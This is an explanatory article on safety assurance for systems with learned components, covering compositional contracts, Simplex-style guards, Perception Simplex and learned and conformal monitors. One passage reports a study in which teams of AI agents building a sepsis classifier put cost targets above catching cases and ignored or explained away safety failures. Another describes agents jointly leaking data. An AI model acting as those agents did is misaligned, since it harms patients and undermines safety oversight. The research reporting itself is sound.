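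Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split the images by lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. The network's heading estimate was correct for 91.25% of bright images and 53.87% of dark ones. The researchers then calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft strays too far from the line within 40 time steps, assuming it very probably starts on the line and pointing straight.

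| Lighting | Probability of error |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Average mix of both | 0.307 |

The figure for the average mix is about ten times the true risk on a bright day and little more than half the true risk in the dark.

Watson and colleagues also give a rule for combining the failure bounds of successive stretches of a journey. Suppose the first stretch fails with probability at most ε and otherwise leaves the aircraft in a condition covered by the analysis of the second. If the second stretch fails with probability at most ε′, the two together fail with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)(1 − ε′). For k stretches with the same bound ε, the combined bound is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With a bound of 1% per stretch, the bound for 100 stretches is 63%.

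A system can also meet a contract with high probability and still fail often in the conditions the contract covers. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines this probability as the probability that a run satisfies A ⇒ G, so runs in which the assumption A is false count as successes. If a contract covers braking in the dark and only 1% of runs take place in the dark, the brakes could fail in half of those runs and the contract would still hold with probability 99.5%. A reviewer should also ask for the failure rate among runs in which the assumption was true.

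### When each part assumes the other's guarantee

Suppose a controller keeps a car below 40 miles an hour as long as a network reads speed signs correctly. The network reads signs correctly as long as the car stays below 40, because faster driving blurs the images. These two contracts together don't guarantee either result. A car doing 60 with misread signs satisfies both contracts, because both assumptions are false.

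Păsăreanu and colleagues note that sound rules for circular cases use induction, for example over time. The car starts below 40. If correct readings up to one moment keep the speed below 40 until the next, and a speed below 40 keeps the next reading correct, then both guarantees hold at every moment.

A single mistake by a learned component can break this chain, and the contracts do not cover what happens afterwards. If the component processes ten images a second and misreads one in 10,000, with independent errors, the chance of an hour without a misreading is 0.9999³⁶⁰⁰⁰, or under 3%. The engineers therefore need another contract covering how the car recovers, or a speed limiter that does not depend on reading signs.

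### Retraining one part

Retraining a component changes the inputs of every component that uses its outputs. Suppose a detector reports pedestrians as one metre nearer than they are. Engineers tune the braking controller with this detector, so that the car stops half a metre short of the reported position and 1.5 metres short of the person. After retraining, the detector reports the correct distance and scores better in its own tests, but the car now stops only half a metre from people. The earlier tests of the controller no longer count as evidence, even though the controller has not changed.

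An explicit contract limits how much work engineers have to repeat when they replace a component. If they had proved that the controller stops safely for any distance error up to two metres, the proof would still hold as long as the new detector stayed within that limit. TaxiNet's weakest assumption does not depend on the network, so engineers who replace the network only need to measure how often the new one violates the assumption. Test results without a stated assumption cannot be reused in this way, because nobody knows which behaviours of the old component they relied on.

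Replacing a part while the system is running can also create untested combinations of states. Esterle, Porter and Woodcock (2021), in *Verification and Uncertainties in Self-integrating System*, consider three components, one of which drives the states of the other two. If the owner swaps that component for a new version, the other two stay in whatever states the old version left them in. The new version may never have run with that combination, and a swap a moment later could leave them in a different one. Esterle and colleagues conclude that testing cannot cover all these cases, and that programmers need a way to build components that guarantees compatible states.

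Language-model agents similarly depend on their surroundings. *AgentS4D* (2026) compared 20 pairings of language models with harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Even the model with the best safety score sometimes behaved unsafely, and its safety rate changed with the harness. A company that updates its harness therefore needs to test the pair again.

### Safe agents in unsafe teams

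Safety for a software agent often means that it cannot do some forbidden thing, such as leaking customer data. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that a team can lack this property even if every member has it. Suppose one agent can read customer records (u₁) and another can send email outside the company (u₂). A leak, f, requires both:

{u₁, u₂} → f.

Two agents can leak data together even when neither can do so alone. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 recorded tool-use sequences from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This shows that such dependencies are common, but not that they are dangerous.

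The theorem rules out checking agents one at a time, but the team can still be checked as a whole. Spera's method starts with all the capabilities the team has, adds whatever they jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. A computer can do this quickly. However, someone must first list every combination of capabilities that makes a new one possible, and an agent may find a combination that is not on the list.

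*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes a way to check a whole team of AI agents before they start. It uses seL4, a small operating-system kernel that controls what each program can access. A common precaution, the "Rule of Two", tests whether a single agent can read untrusted text, reach private data and also change things. A team whose agents pass text to one another can have all three abilities even if no single agent does. The check therefore maps every path text can take and traces where untrusted text and private data could end up. Because the kernel also enforces the permitted channels, this map should be more reliable than a diagram of how the agents are supposed to communicate.

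Mapping access does not help when the danger lies in the agents' judgement. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Anthropic model. The task was to build a classifier that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, catching at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No classifier could do both, because treating 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 already costs $1,445 on average. The result therefore shows which goal the agents put first.

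With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) reports the same tendency across 12 tasks, where teams achieved more of the business goal but followed safety guidelines less closely than single agents.

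Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to check the complete system for safety failures, and more likely to ignore or explain away any they found. In assume-guarantee terms, each agent's contract covered only its own module, so no agent was responsible for the patients. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to combine a written safety specification for the whole system with one agent who had the authority to enforce it in any module.

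Researchers disagree about whether better models will solve the problem. *Position* (2026), a paper on the safety and fairness of AI agents, argues that such failures become more pronounced as models get larger. Srinivasan and colleagues found no clear trend. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on another, so a small gap on one task gives a developer no reason to expect a small gap on the next.

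When a team of agents fails, the cause may be a weakness in one agent rather than the way the agents interact. To find out which, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, recommend disconnecting the agents and running the test again. If the failure is unchanged, one agent probably already had the weakness. They add that interaction can also reduce risk, depending on the models, their roles and how they communicate.

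### Contracts between systems that meet in operation

All these methods require engineers to know the parts in advance. But a lorry may join a convoy behind another manufacturer's lorry that its own designers never saw. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (2014) points out that a robot that learns tasks by demonstration has no final behaviour to certify at the factory. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) describes Rushby's proposal to finish certification "just in time", with methods that engineers normally use during development, and a related idea called conditional safety certificates.

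A conditional safety certificate is a contract with several variants, which a computer evaluates when systems meet. According to *WAP* (2021), experts or an authorised body check the safety argument and issue the certificate beforehand. Each variant links a guarantee to demands on the partner and to evidence that the system gathers in operation. A certificate for the following lorry might look like this:

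| Guarantee | Demand on the lorry in front | Evidence at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Safe at a gap of 0.5 seconds | Announces braking within 0.1 seconds | Radio and radar both work |
| Safe at a gap of 2 seconds | None | Radar works |
| No guarantee; the lorry leaves the convoy | None | None |

If the lorry in front has a certificate that meets the demand, the two certificates combine into one for the pair.

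For this to work, each system needs to know a good deal about the other. Kabir and Papadopoulos, in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, list the partner's current state, parameter values, guarantees, safety certificates and recommended actions. Esterle and colleagues add the partner's abilities and its observations of its surroundings. The systems also need a common protocol and shared definitions. A "braking distance" is of little use if one manufacturer measures it with an empty lorry and the other with a full load.

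Kabir and Papadopoulos object that predefined contracts cover only the situations that designers foresaw. They propose that each system carry a model of its own reliability, and that partner systems combine these models during operation. In their example, three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot reports which of its three tools work. The combined model then determines whether the current assignment of tasks is safe, whether another would be, or whether work must stop. For example, no assignment works if two of the robots can only tighten.

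The example does not really answer their objection, because an engineer could have listed every case in advance. Each robot has three tools that either work or fail, which gives it eight possible states, so three robots have 8³ = 512 combined states. With six ways to assign the jobs, there are 3,072 cases. A partner with unfamiliar abilities would be a harder test.

A false claim defeats either method. If a robot reports that its broken drill works, the model can reason validly from that report to the conclusion that the assignment is safe, and the workpiece gets no hole. The claim might be false because of a faulty sensor, a different definition, a deliberate lie, or a certificate that predates the partner's last retraining. A digital signature shows who issued a certificate, but not that its contents are still true. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*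 (2019) proposes certifying the system again whenever the underlying models change during operation. That helps with outdated certificates only if the owner updates those models after retraining.

A system can check some of its partner's claims for itself. Esterle and colleagues give the example of robots that join together to form a structure. An outside observer can verify the structure's shape but must rely on each robot to report whether it is stable. Similarly, the following lorry can compare braking announcements with its radar readings and fall back to the two-second gap if they disagree. But it may discover the disagreement only when the lorry in front is already braking hard, and at 25 metres a second a half-second gap is 12.5 metres.

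## Guards without machine learning, and where they run out

A lorry that falls back to a longer gap when its partner's announcements disagree with its radar has a simple guard. Comparing two readings takes a few lines of ordinary code, which engineers can check completely. Many developers nevertheless use learned components as guards. The argument for using machine learning to check machine learning has four premises:

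1. The system acts too fast and too often for people to check it.
2. Nobody can write down as rules what counts as correct.
3. The check needs a picture of the world that only learned perception can supply.
4. A learned checker can be good enough to help.

Either premise 2 or premise 3 is enough to rule out a conventional checker, because such a checker needs both written rules and a picture of the world to apply them to. Premise 4 depends on measurements of how learned monitors perform, while the other three depend on how much a guard can do without machine learning.

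### Speed and the Simplex architecture

Premise 1 holds for robotaxis. Waymo has only about one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars, and remote staff at both Waymo and its rival Zoox (2026) advise a car only when it sends a request. This shows that the checking has to be automatic, but not that it has to use machine learning, because conventional programs can also be very fast.

The standard design for an automatic guard is the Simplex architecture. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it, originally so that engineers could safely try out complex new controllers on dangerous machinery. It has three parts:

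- A high-performance controller, which nobody has verified, normally runs the machine.
- A backup controller, simple enough to verify, can stop the machine or bring it back to a safe state.
- A switch hands control to the backup before the machine leaves the region from which the backup can still recover.

The backup does not have to do the same job as the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* treats this difference as fundamental, because the backup gives up capability so that engineers can analyse its behaviour.

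Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a small example in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A motor turned a horizontal arm, and a rod hinged to its end had to stay balanced upright. A neural network with 769 parameters controlled the motor. The backup was a conventional controller whose correction was proportional to the error.

Four numbers make up the state x of this machine: the angles of the rod and the arm, and the speeds at which those angles change. The researchers calculated a region of states from which the backup can return the rod to upright:

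xᵀPx < 1,

where P is a 4 × 4 table of constants. The left side serves as an index of instability. It is 0 when the rod is balanced, and at 1 recovery is no longer certain. The switch hands control to the backup when the index reaches 1, and gives it back to the network only when the index has fallen below 0.1. If it gave control back at 0.99, the two controllers might alternate many times a second.

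Computing the index took at most 0.4 microseconds in 10,000 samples. The switch ran every 2 milliseconds, about a hundredth of a person's reaction time. A round trip to the neural network took between 0.3 and 4 milliseconds, so the switch also checked that the network's commands were arriving on time. When a push left the network unable to balance the rod, the backup took over, steadied the rod and returned control to the network.

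The switch should also test the predicted next state instead of the current one. If the index is 0.95 and the network issues a bad command, then by the next check the rod may have passed the point where the backup can save it. Nesti and colleagues left out this prediction to save computing time, because the region they had calculated was much smaller than the true one. They sampled the calculated region's boundary while varying their model's parameters by 5% and found no unrecoverable states, but they acknowledged that sampling cannot prove there are none.

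The recoverable region is harder to calculate for a more complicated machine. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), this limits how well the switching can work. Underestimating the region makes the switch intervene unnecessarily, and overestimating it makes the switch act too late. For a wheeled rover, Nesti and colleagues instead used a safety envelope with zones defined by the measured distance to walls and obstacles.

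A Simplex layout also does not make the backup independent of the controller it replaces. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) requires engineers to analyse shared sensors, power supplies, processors and timing, and to show that the switch detects hazards early enough.

### Rules for what must not happen

Nobody knows how to write a program that drives through a city by explicit rules alone. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for using machine learning, which provides functions that engineers find impossible to program. Premise 2 is therefore close to true by definition for the complete driving task.

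A guard needs much less, because it only has to recognise what must not happen. The pendulum's rule is a single inequality that doesn't describe how the network balances the rod.

A rule against collisions does not even have to name the obstacles, as Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, show. Let O₁ to O_M be the areas that M obstacles occupy, and xₜ the car's position at time t. Avoiding every obstacle is the same as satisfying

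xₜ ∉ O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M.

The guard needs only the combined area where the car cannot go. It does not need to distinguish a pedestrian from a lamp post, although the type of object still helps the main system predict movement and drive smoothly.

A fatal crash in Arizona in March 2018 shows the advantage of not classifying objects. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe how an Uber test car's sensors detected a pedestrian walking a bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified the victim variously as a vehicle, "other", a bicycle and unknown. Because the classification kept changing, the software never established a path for the victim. A guard that does not classify objects cannot make this mistake, although it still has to predict where a moving person will be.

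Plans, schedules and designs can also be easy to check. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that it does not matter how an AI system arrived at a design if an analysis tool or simulator can test the result. *GURU* (2026) applies the Simplex pattern to a hierarchy of software agents. Validated solvers and collision-avoidance algorithms form the backup tier, and a rules engine decides when they replace the learned agents.

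Other requirements can't be handled even partially in this way. If an agent issues refunds, a conventional guard can block any refund larger than the price paid, but deciding whether a customer deserves one requires understanding the complaint. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard against racial bias may need its own learned component to infer race if the application's data leave it out. Premise 2 is therefore true of many judgements about language and people, but false of many physical dangers.

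### Where the guard gets its picture of the world

A guard cannot enforce a rule against collisions unless it can locate obstacles. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore classify guarded systems by what their guards depend on. In an assuredly guarded system, the guards use no machine learning for perception or action, so engineers can assure them by conventional methods. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guards depend on machine learning, usually for perception.

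A drone controlled by a neural network can be reliably guarded if it is safe anywhere inside a fixed block of airspace, called a geofence. A conventional navigation system checks the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the network if the drone leaves the geofence. Engineers can put many robots in a "virtual cage" of this kind.

Designers can sometimes move a system into this class by changing its task. An autonomous shuttle bus that shares its route with cars and pedestrians needs learned perception to detect them. On a dedicated track or rails, the bus no longer needs such sophisticated perception. The operator must pay for the track and loses the freedom to change routes, but the assurance problem becomes much smaller.

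A self-driving car in city traffic usually has a guard whose safety is not assured, because the guard relies on a model of the car's surroundings built by learned perception. Even if engineers have proved that the guard rejects every action that would hit something in the model, it will approve a path through a pedestrian who is missing from the model.

One compromise is to give the guard a second, simpler model built by conventional software. Some self-driving cars do this with an automatic emergency brake, like those in ordinary cars, that stops the car when it detects an imminent collision. Whether this makes premise 3 false depends on how much such a guard can reliably detect.

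### Perception Simplex

Perception Simplex attempts to prove which obstacles a guard can detect. Bansal and colleagues began with four fatal crashes that occurred under automated control and had public investigation reports. In each crash, the system had either failed to detect an obstacle or ignored it, so they built a guard for this one fault.

The guard uses Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm with no learned parts. A lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams. On a flat road, the line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is level. When a beam hits something upright, the line turns sharply upwards, and the algorithm marks an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10 degrees.

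The beams spread apart with distance, so a low object far away can fit between two of them. The researchers used geometry to calculate how tall an obstacle must be at each distance for the algorithm to find it. They then drew a straight line that stays at or above the calculated heights. The algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and on the algorithm's settings.

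This bound also yields a maximum safe speed. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance vL during a response delay L, and then v²/2a while braking with deceleration a. It can stop within a distance D if these add up to no more than D. Solving for v gives

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

In an invented example with k = 0.02 and b = 0.1, the guard is certain to detect a 1-metre-high obstacle up to (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.02 = 45 metres away. If the car brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second, the highest speed from which it can stop within that distance is √(9 + 540) − 3, or about 20 metres a second. The table also shows results for a lower obstacle, and for poor visibility if the lidar has a clear-weather range of 100 metres. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

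| Invented case | Certain detection up to | Maximum safe speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m obstacle, clear air | 45 m | 20.4 m/s (46 mph) |
| 0.5 m obstacle, clear air | 20 m | 12.8 m/s (29 mph) |
| 1 m obstacle, haze | 10 m | 8.4 m/s (19 mph) |
| 1 m obstacle, dense fog | 1 m | 1.6 m/s (3.5 mph) |

Someone, presumably a regulator, has to decide how large an obstacle must be to count. Choosing half a metre instead of a metre changes the speed limit by 17 miles an hour.

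Within its conditions, this is a stronger result than an error rate, because it leaves no exceptions. The conditions are:

- Every laser beam returns from the first solid thing it hits, which rules out very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle is wide enough for a beam to hit it. At 75 metres, the lidar in the researchers' road data needs a width of less than 18 centimetres.
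- At least one beam hits the road in front of the obstacle. The main lidar therefore can't cover the nearest few metres, and the car needs other sensors there.
- The obstacle is standing still or moving away.

The guard compares its own list of obstacles with the learned system's list. If the learned system has also found an obstacle, the guard does nothing about it. If the learned system has missed one that the car might hit before it can stop, the guard brakes.

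The guard therefore checks only whether the learned system has detected each obstacle, not what the car does next. Suppose a deer jumps into the road and the learned system misses it. The guard brakes, but releases the brakes as soon as the learned system detects the deer, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues chose this behaviour because hitting the deer may be better than swerving into other traffic, and the guard has no way to determine which is better.

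The researchers tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars. Of 98,224 labelled obstacles, 7,565 were far enough away for the lidar to cover and posed a risk of collision. An automated comparison matched 7,402 of them. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and decided that the algorithm had missed none. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object or out of place, and in ten the algorithm had split one vehicle into several pieces. The same vehicle can appear in many successive frames, so the 7,565 labels represent far fewer separate objects.

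They also ran 2,400 simulations with a car stopped ahead. With the settings used, the maximum safe speed was 17.71 metres a second, or about 40 miles an hour. Below that speed, a guarded car whose learned system had missed the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the start of the run. Above it, the guarded car had more collisions.

The speed limit is low because the guaranteed range is short. The simulated lidar could reach 100 metres, but the formula implies that it is certain to detect the rear of a saloon car only up to about 21 metres away. The researchers assumed a delay of 10 milliseconds, although the longest delays they measured for the guard's two stages add up to 48 milliseconds. Using the longer delay lowers the limit only slightly, to about 17.4 metres a second.

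The guard was still faster than the software it checked. Its obstacle detection took 7 milliseconds on average and 38 at worst, compared with 69 and 129 for the learned system's segmentation stage.

### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex treats everything in view as if it were in the car's lane, so it can brake for an object the car would have passed safely. It could avoid this by using lane positions, but those come from a learned component, which safety standards do not allow a verified guard to use.

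Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, a paper from May 2026, relax this restriction and let information flow both ways. In one direction, the guard tells the learned system what is wrong with its plan:

1. The learned system proposes an action.
2. If the action passes the guard's safety check, the car carries it out.
3. If it fails, the guard sends the learned system the safety constraints, such as the position of an obstacle, and asks for a new proposal.
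4. If the new proposal passes the check, the car carries it out.
5. Otherwise the guard applies its own safe action, which is to brake.

The safety theorem for this algorithm rests on three assumptions. The check must never pass an unsafe action. The car must start in a set of states where a verified safe action is always available and keeps the car in that set. The guard must be operating within its stated limits. Under these assumptions, the algorithm always chooses an action that satisfies the safety constraints, because a learned proposal is used only if it passes the check, and the fallback is safe by assumption.

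The theorem covers one decision at a time, so an approved action is guaranteed to leave the car with a safe fallback for the next decision only if the constraints require one. The algorithm also sets no time limit for the second proposal, and a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres for every tenth of a second the proposal takes.

In the other direction, the guard uses some of the learned system's outputs. Whether it may use an output depends on how the function that produces that output is connected to the learned obstacle detector, the component being guarded.

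| Learned function | Example | May the guard use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: neither function depends on the other | Lane detection | Yes |
| Upstream: the obstacle detector depends on it | Preparing the sensor data | No, because one fault could then mislead both the detector and the guard |
| Downstream: it depends on the obstacle detector | Planning | No, because it would create a loop that the proof does not cover |

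The analysis assumes that faults spread only along these dependencies, that the dependencies contain no loops, and that they all lead to one final function, such as planning. Let D mean that the learned obstacle detector has failed, B that lane detection has failed, and A that the final output is faulty. The theorem is then

P(A | D and not B) = 0.

A failure of obstacle detection alone therefore still cannot cause a faulty output, just as in Perception Simplex.

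The guard becomes weaker if both functions fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane-detection fault reaches the final output directly, f₂ the probability that an unguarded obstacle-detection fault does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the guard. With both faults present, the probability of a faulty output is f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ without a guard, f₁ with Perception Simplex, and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex. With invented values of f₁ = 0.2 and f₂ = f₃ = 0.5, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4.

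For example, the learned system may miss a parked lorry and also misplace the lane boundary, so that the lorry seems to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex might only release the accelerator. Bansal and colleagues reply that neither design guaranteed safety in this situation, because a car with either one needs correct lane detection to be safe, just as it needs working brakes. They describe the guarantee fairly, but the driver would still be safer with Perception Simplex, the older design.

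The double failure may also be more likely than it appears from the dependency diagram. In the tests, a single end-to-end network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane and obstacle outputs. Neither output feeds into the other, so they meet the definition of independence, but a fault in a shared part of the network could corrupt both.

The researchers used a simulator to test the use of lane information, running each combination of design and obstacle position ten times. They made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle, either in the car's lane or close to it in a neighbouring lane. The sensors and lane detection worked correctly, and there was no other traffic.

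| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a neighbouring lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | Collided in all 10 runs | Completed 10 of 10 routes, in 10.5 seconds on average |
| Perception Simplex | No collisions; completed no routes | Completed 1 of 10 routes, in 15.3 seconds |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information only | No collisions; completed no routes | Completed 7 of 10 routes, in an average of 15.1 seconds |

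The improvement from one completed route to seven is large, but it comes from one simple scene. TransFuser++ could not accept constraints from the guard, so the researchers tested replanning separately, with a different planner and simulator. In that test, the car completed 29 of 39 routes despite a missed obstacle in its lane, because the planner sometimes changed lanes early enough to avoid an emergency stop. Nobody has shown both directions working together in one car.

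### The cost of crude guards

The guards that engineers can verify tend to be crude. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that crude guards stop the car when nothing is wrong and leave some hazards uncovered.

The first problem is false alarms. If a cardboard box is lying in the road, the main system may recognise it and prepare to drive over it, while an emergency brake that cannot distinguish cardboard from concrete stops the car abruptly. Even a very low rate of false alarms adds up across a fleet. A guard that checks the road ten times a second and raises one false alarm in a million checks would cause one needless stop in about 28 hours of driving. In a fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, that would be more than 1,000 needless stops a day, some of them with another car close behind.

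The second problem is that an emergency brake covers only a small part of what can go wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which the emergency brakes then on sale were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at junctions. Some hazards involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of cases in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders, and a guard that only stops the car could make these worse.

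One reply to the complaint about coverage is that accidents have many causes, but only a few responses are useful in the last second before a crash, essentially braking or swerving. A guard therefore does not have to understand how the danger arose. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it could be acceptable if engineers can show that it will always choose and carry out the right response.

The reply is weaker than it seems, because acting one second before impact is often too late. With the braking figures from the invented example, a car at 20 metres a second needs 43 metres to stop, so the guard has to act about 2.2 seconds before impact. If it acts only one second before impact, the car still hits the obstacle at almost 17 metres a second.

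A guard that looks two seconds ahead has to take the circumstances into account. A pedestrian on the pavement, two metres from the path of a car travelling at 13 metres a second, could walk in front of it in 1.4 seconds, but the car needs 2.7 seconds to stop. A guard that assumed the worst would therefore brake for nearly everyone near the kerb. To avoid that, it has to predict whether each pedestrian is about to step out, and such predictions usually come from learned components.

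Premise 3 is therefore false for a stationary obstacle in clear air but largely true for people and vehicles that may move into the car's path.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a set of specialised guards could be less disruptive than a single general one. In slow traffic, a forward radar could trigger the emergency brake. On a motorway, cameras with conventional image processing could look further ahead, and the guard could reduce the car's speed gradually. Each guard would have its own "micro-ODD", a narrow operational design domain chosen to suit what that guard can detect and do. The car would also need a detector to select the right guard, and engineers would have to assure that detector too. They think the detector might work without machine learning because its task seems fairly simple, but they have not shown that it would.

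### Minimising trust or seeking assurance

Engineers who cannot do without learned perception have two broad strategies, which Bloomfield and Rushby call the dependability and trustworthiness perspectives.

The dependability perspective requires near-complete understanding of every critical component. Since nobody understands large neural networks that well, its supporters surround them with simpler components and try to make safety depend on the networks as little as possible. In the pure form of this approach, which Simplex follows, the safety argument does not rely on how well the learned parts perform.

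Developers who take the trustworthiness perspective seek assurance of the learned components themselves. They select training data to cover known hazards, test and analyse the network, restrict what it can do, and use the results as evidence of safety. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these good practices but argue that they do not yet justify enough confidence in a car's model of the world. For example, proofs that a network's output stays stable under small changes to its input have worked only on relatively simple systems, such as ACAS Xu.

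Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective but accept that most systems will fall between the two perspectives, because guards that need no learned perception are so hard to build. Layered designs can combine the two by backing up learned guards with simpler ones.

Zoox's robotaxi has a mixed design. A separate collision checker, with its own perception and algorithms, can intervene if the main system plans an unsafe path. Zoox's job advertisement *Software Engineer* (2026) describes the perception in its collision avoidance system as a combination of "geometric, interpretable algorithms and deep learning". Engineers could assess the geometric part much as Bansal and colleagues assessed Depth Clustering. Wherever safety depends on the deep-learning part, they need evidence about how often it fails. Zoox's published safety framework does not give its fleet's current safety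 figure (The Next Web, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell how well the combination works.

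## Learned monitors: how they work and what they miss

A learned monitor, such as the learned part of Zoox's collision checker, helps only if it catches enough errors without raising too many false alarms. Only measurement can show whether a particular monitor does this.

Monitors rarely have access to the right answer. If a car had a certain way to identify pedestrians, it would not need a pedestrian detector. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, explains that engineers often lack correct labels in operation, so they use proxies, such as a change in the mix of inputs. A learned monitor looks for signs that tend to accompany errors and misses errors that occur without them.

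| Kind of monitor | What it examines | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Whether a case resembles the training data | A wrong answer to a familiar-looking case |
| Uncertainty | The component's confidence, or disagreement among several versions of it | A confident mistake that all versions share |
| Output | The component's answers, actions or written reasoning | A plausible wrong answer |
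| Internal | Activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output | A fault that leaves no pattern the monitor can recognise |

### Input monitors

A novelty detector looks for unfamiliar objects, while an operational-domain detector looks for conditions outside the system's intended range, such as fog.

Novelty detectors compare a network's internal representation of a new object, which is a list of numbers, with its representations of known objects. The National Academies point out that networks learn only the features that their training task requires. A network trained only to separate cars from lorries might learn to use just their size. It could then represent a horse-drawn carriage with almost the same numbers as a lorry, and the detector would find nothing unusual. More varied training data helps, but nobody can guarantee that it varies in every way that will matter.

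Input monitors also miss changes in what counts as the right answer. If a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30, customers' emails may look the same, but an agent trained on old decisions will approve refunds it should refuse. Engineers call this concept drift, to distinguish it from data drift, in which the inputs change.

Training data for a novelty detector is hard to collect because once developers have pictures of an unfamiliar object, they usually want to train the main component on them, which makes the object familiar. The Academies suggest varying known properties, such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles, and holding back some unusual examples for testing. For an operational-domain detector, developers would collect examples of all the ways the system could leave its domain and train a classifier to recognise the boundary.

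Such a detector makes errors, as any learned component does. The Academies object that its measured error rate is valid only if the test examples represent the conditions it will meet outside the domain. Nobody can check this before deployment. Having independent teams collect the test data makes gaps less likely, but the error rate still depends on the assumption that the examples are representative.

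The detector can still be useful. If it catches nine fog banks out of ten, it keeps the car out of those nine. But having a fog detector does not prove that the car drives only in clear weather, so an assurance case cannot treat that as a fact.

### Conformal anomaly detection

An input monitor usually produces a score, and engineers have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal anomaly detection sets this threshold in a way that limits false alarms. *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes a version fast enough to use while a machine is running:

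1. Choose a nonconformity score, a number that is higher for stranger cases. It could be the distance between a new image and the most similar training image.
2. Keep n normal cases out of the training data. These form the calibration set. Compute their scores in advance.
3. Compute the score of each new case, and convert it into a p-value:

   p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (n + 1)

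4. Raise an alarm if p is no higher than a chosen threshold ε.

Suppose there are 99 calibration images. If a new image scores higher than all of them, its p-value is (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. If four calibration images score at least as high, the p-value is 0.05.

The guarantee rests on exchangeability, which means that all orderings of the calibration cases and the new case are equally likely. If the new image is normal and the 100 images are exchangeable, it is no more likely than any of the others to have the highest score, so the chance that its p-value is 0.01 is at most 1 in 100. For a p-value of 0.05 or less, its score must be among the five highest, which has a chance of at most 5 in 100. In general, the probability of a false alarm is at most ε, whichever score the engineers chose.

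With n calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a threshold of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 cases. The bound on the false-alarm rate is an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With 99 independent cases and a threshold of 0.01, the chance that all 99 scores fall below the top 2% of normal scores is 0.98⁹⁹, or about 13.5%. About one calibration set in seven would therefore produce a monitor with a false-alarm rate above 2%.

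The false-alarm limit applies to each check, so frequent checks can still produce many false alarms. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a threshold of 1 in 1,000 on data sampled every ten seconds, and reports an expected rate of about one false alarm every three hours.

The method limits the false-alarm rate but guarantees nothing about detection. If the nonconformity score were a random number unrelated to the image, a monitor with ε = 0.05 would still raise false alarms on at most 5% of normal images, but it would also catch at most 5% of dangerous ones. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the guarantee is a property of the calibration procedure, not of the detector. The choice of score also determines what the monitor misses. The graph network's score emphasises sudden increases, which makes it less sensitive to slow changes.

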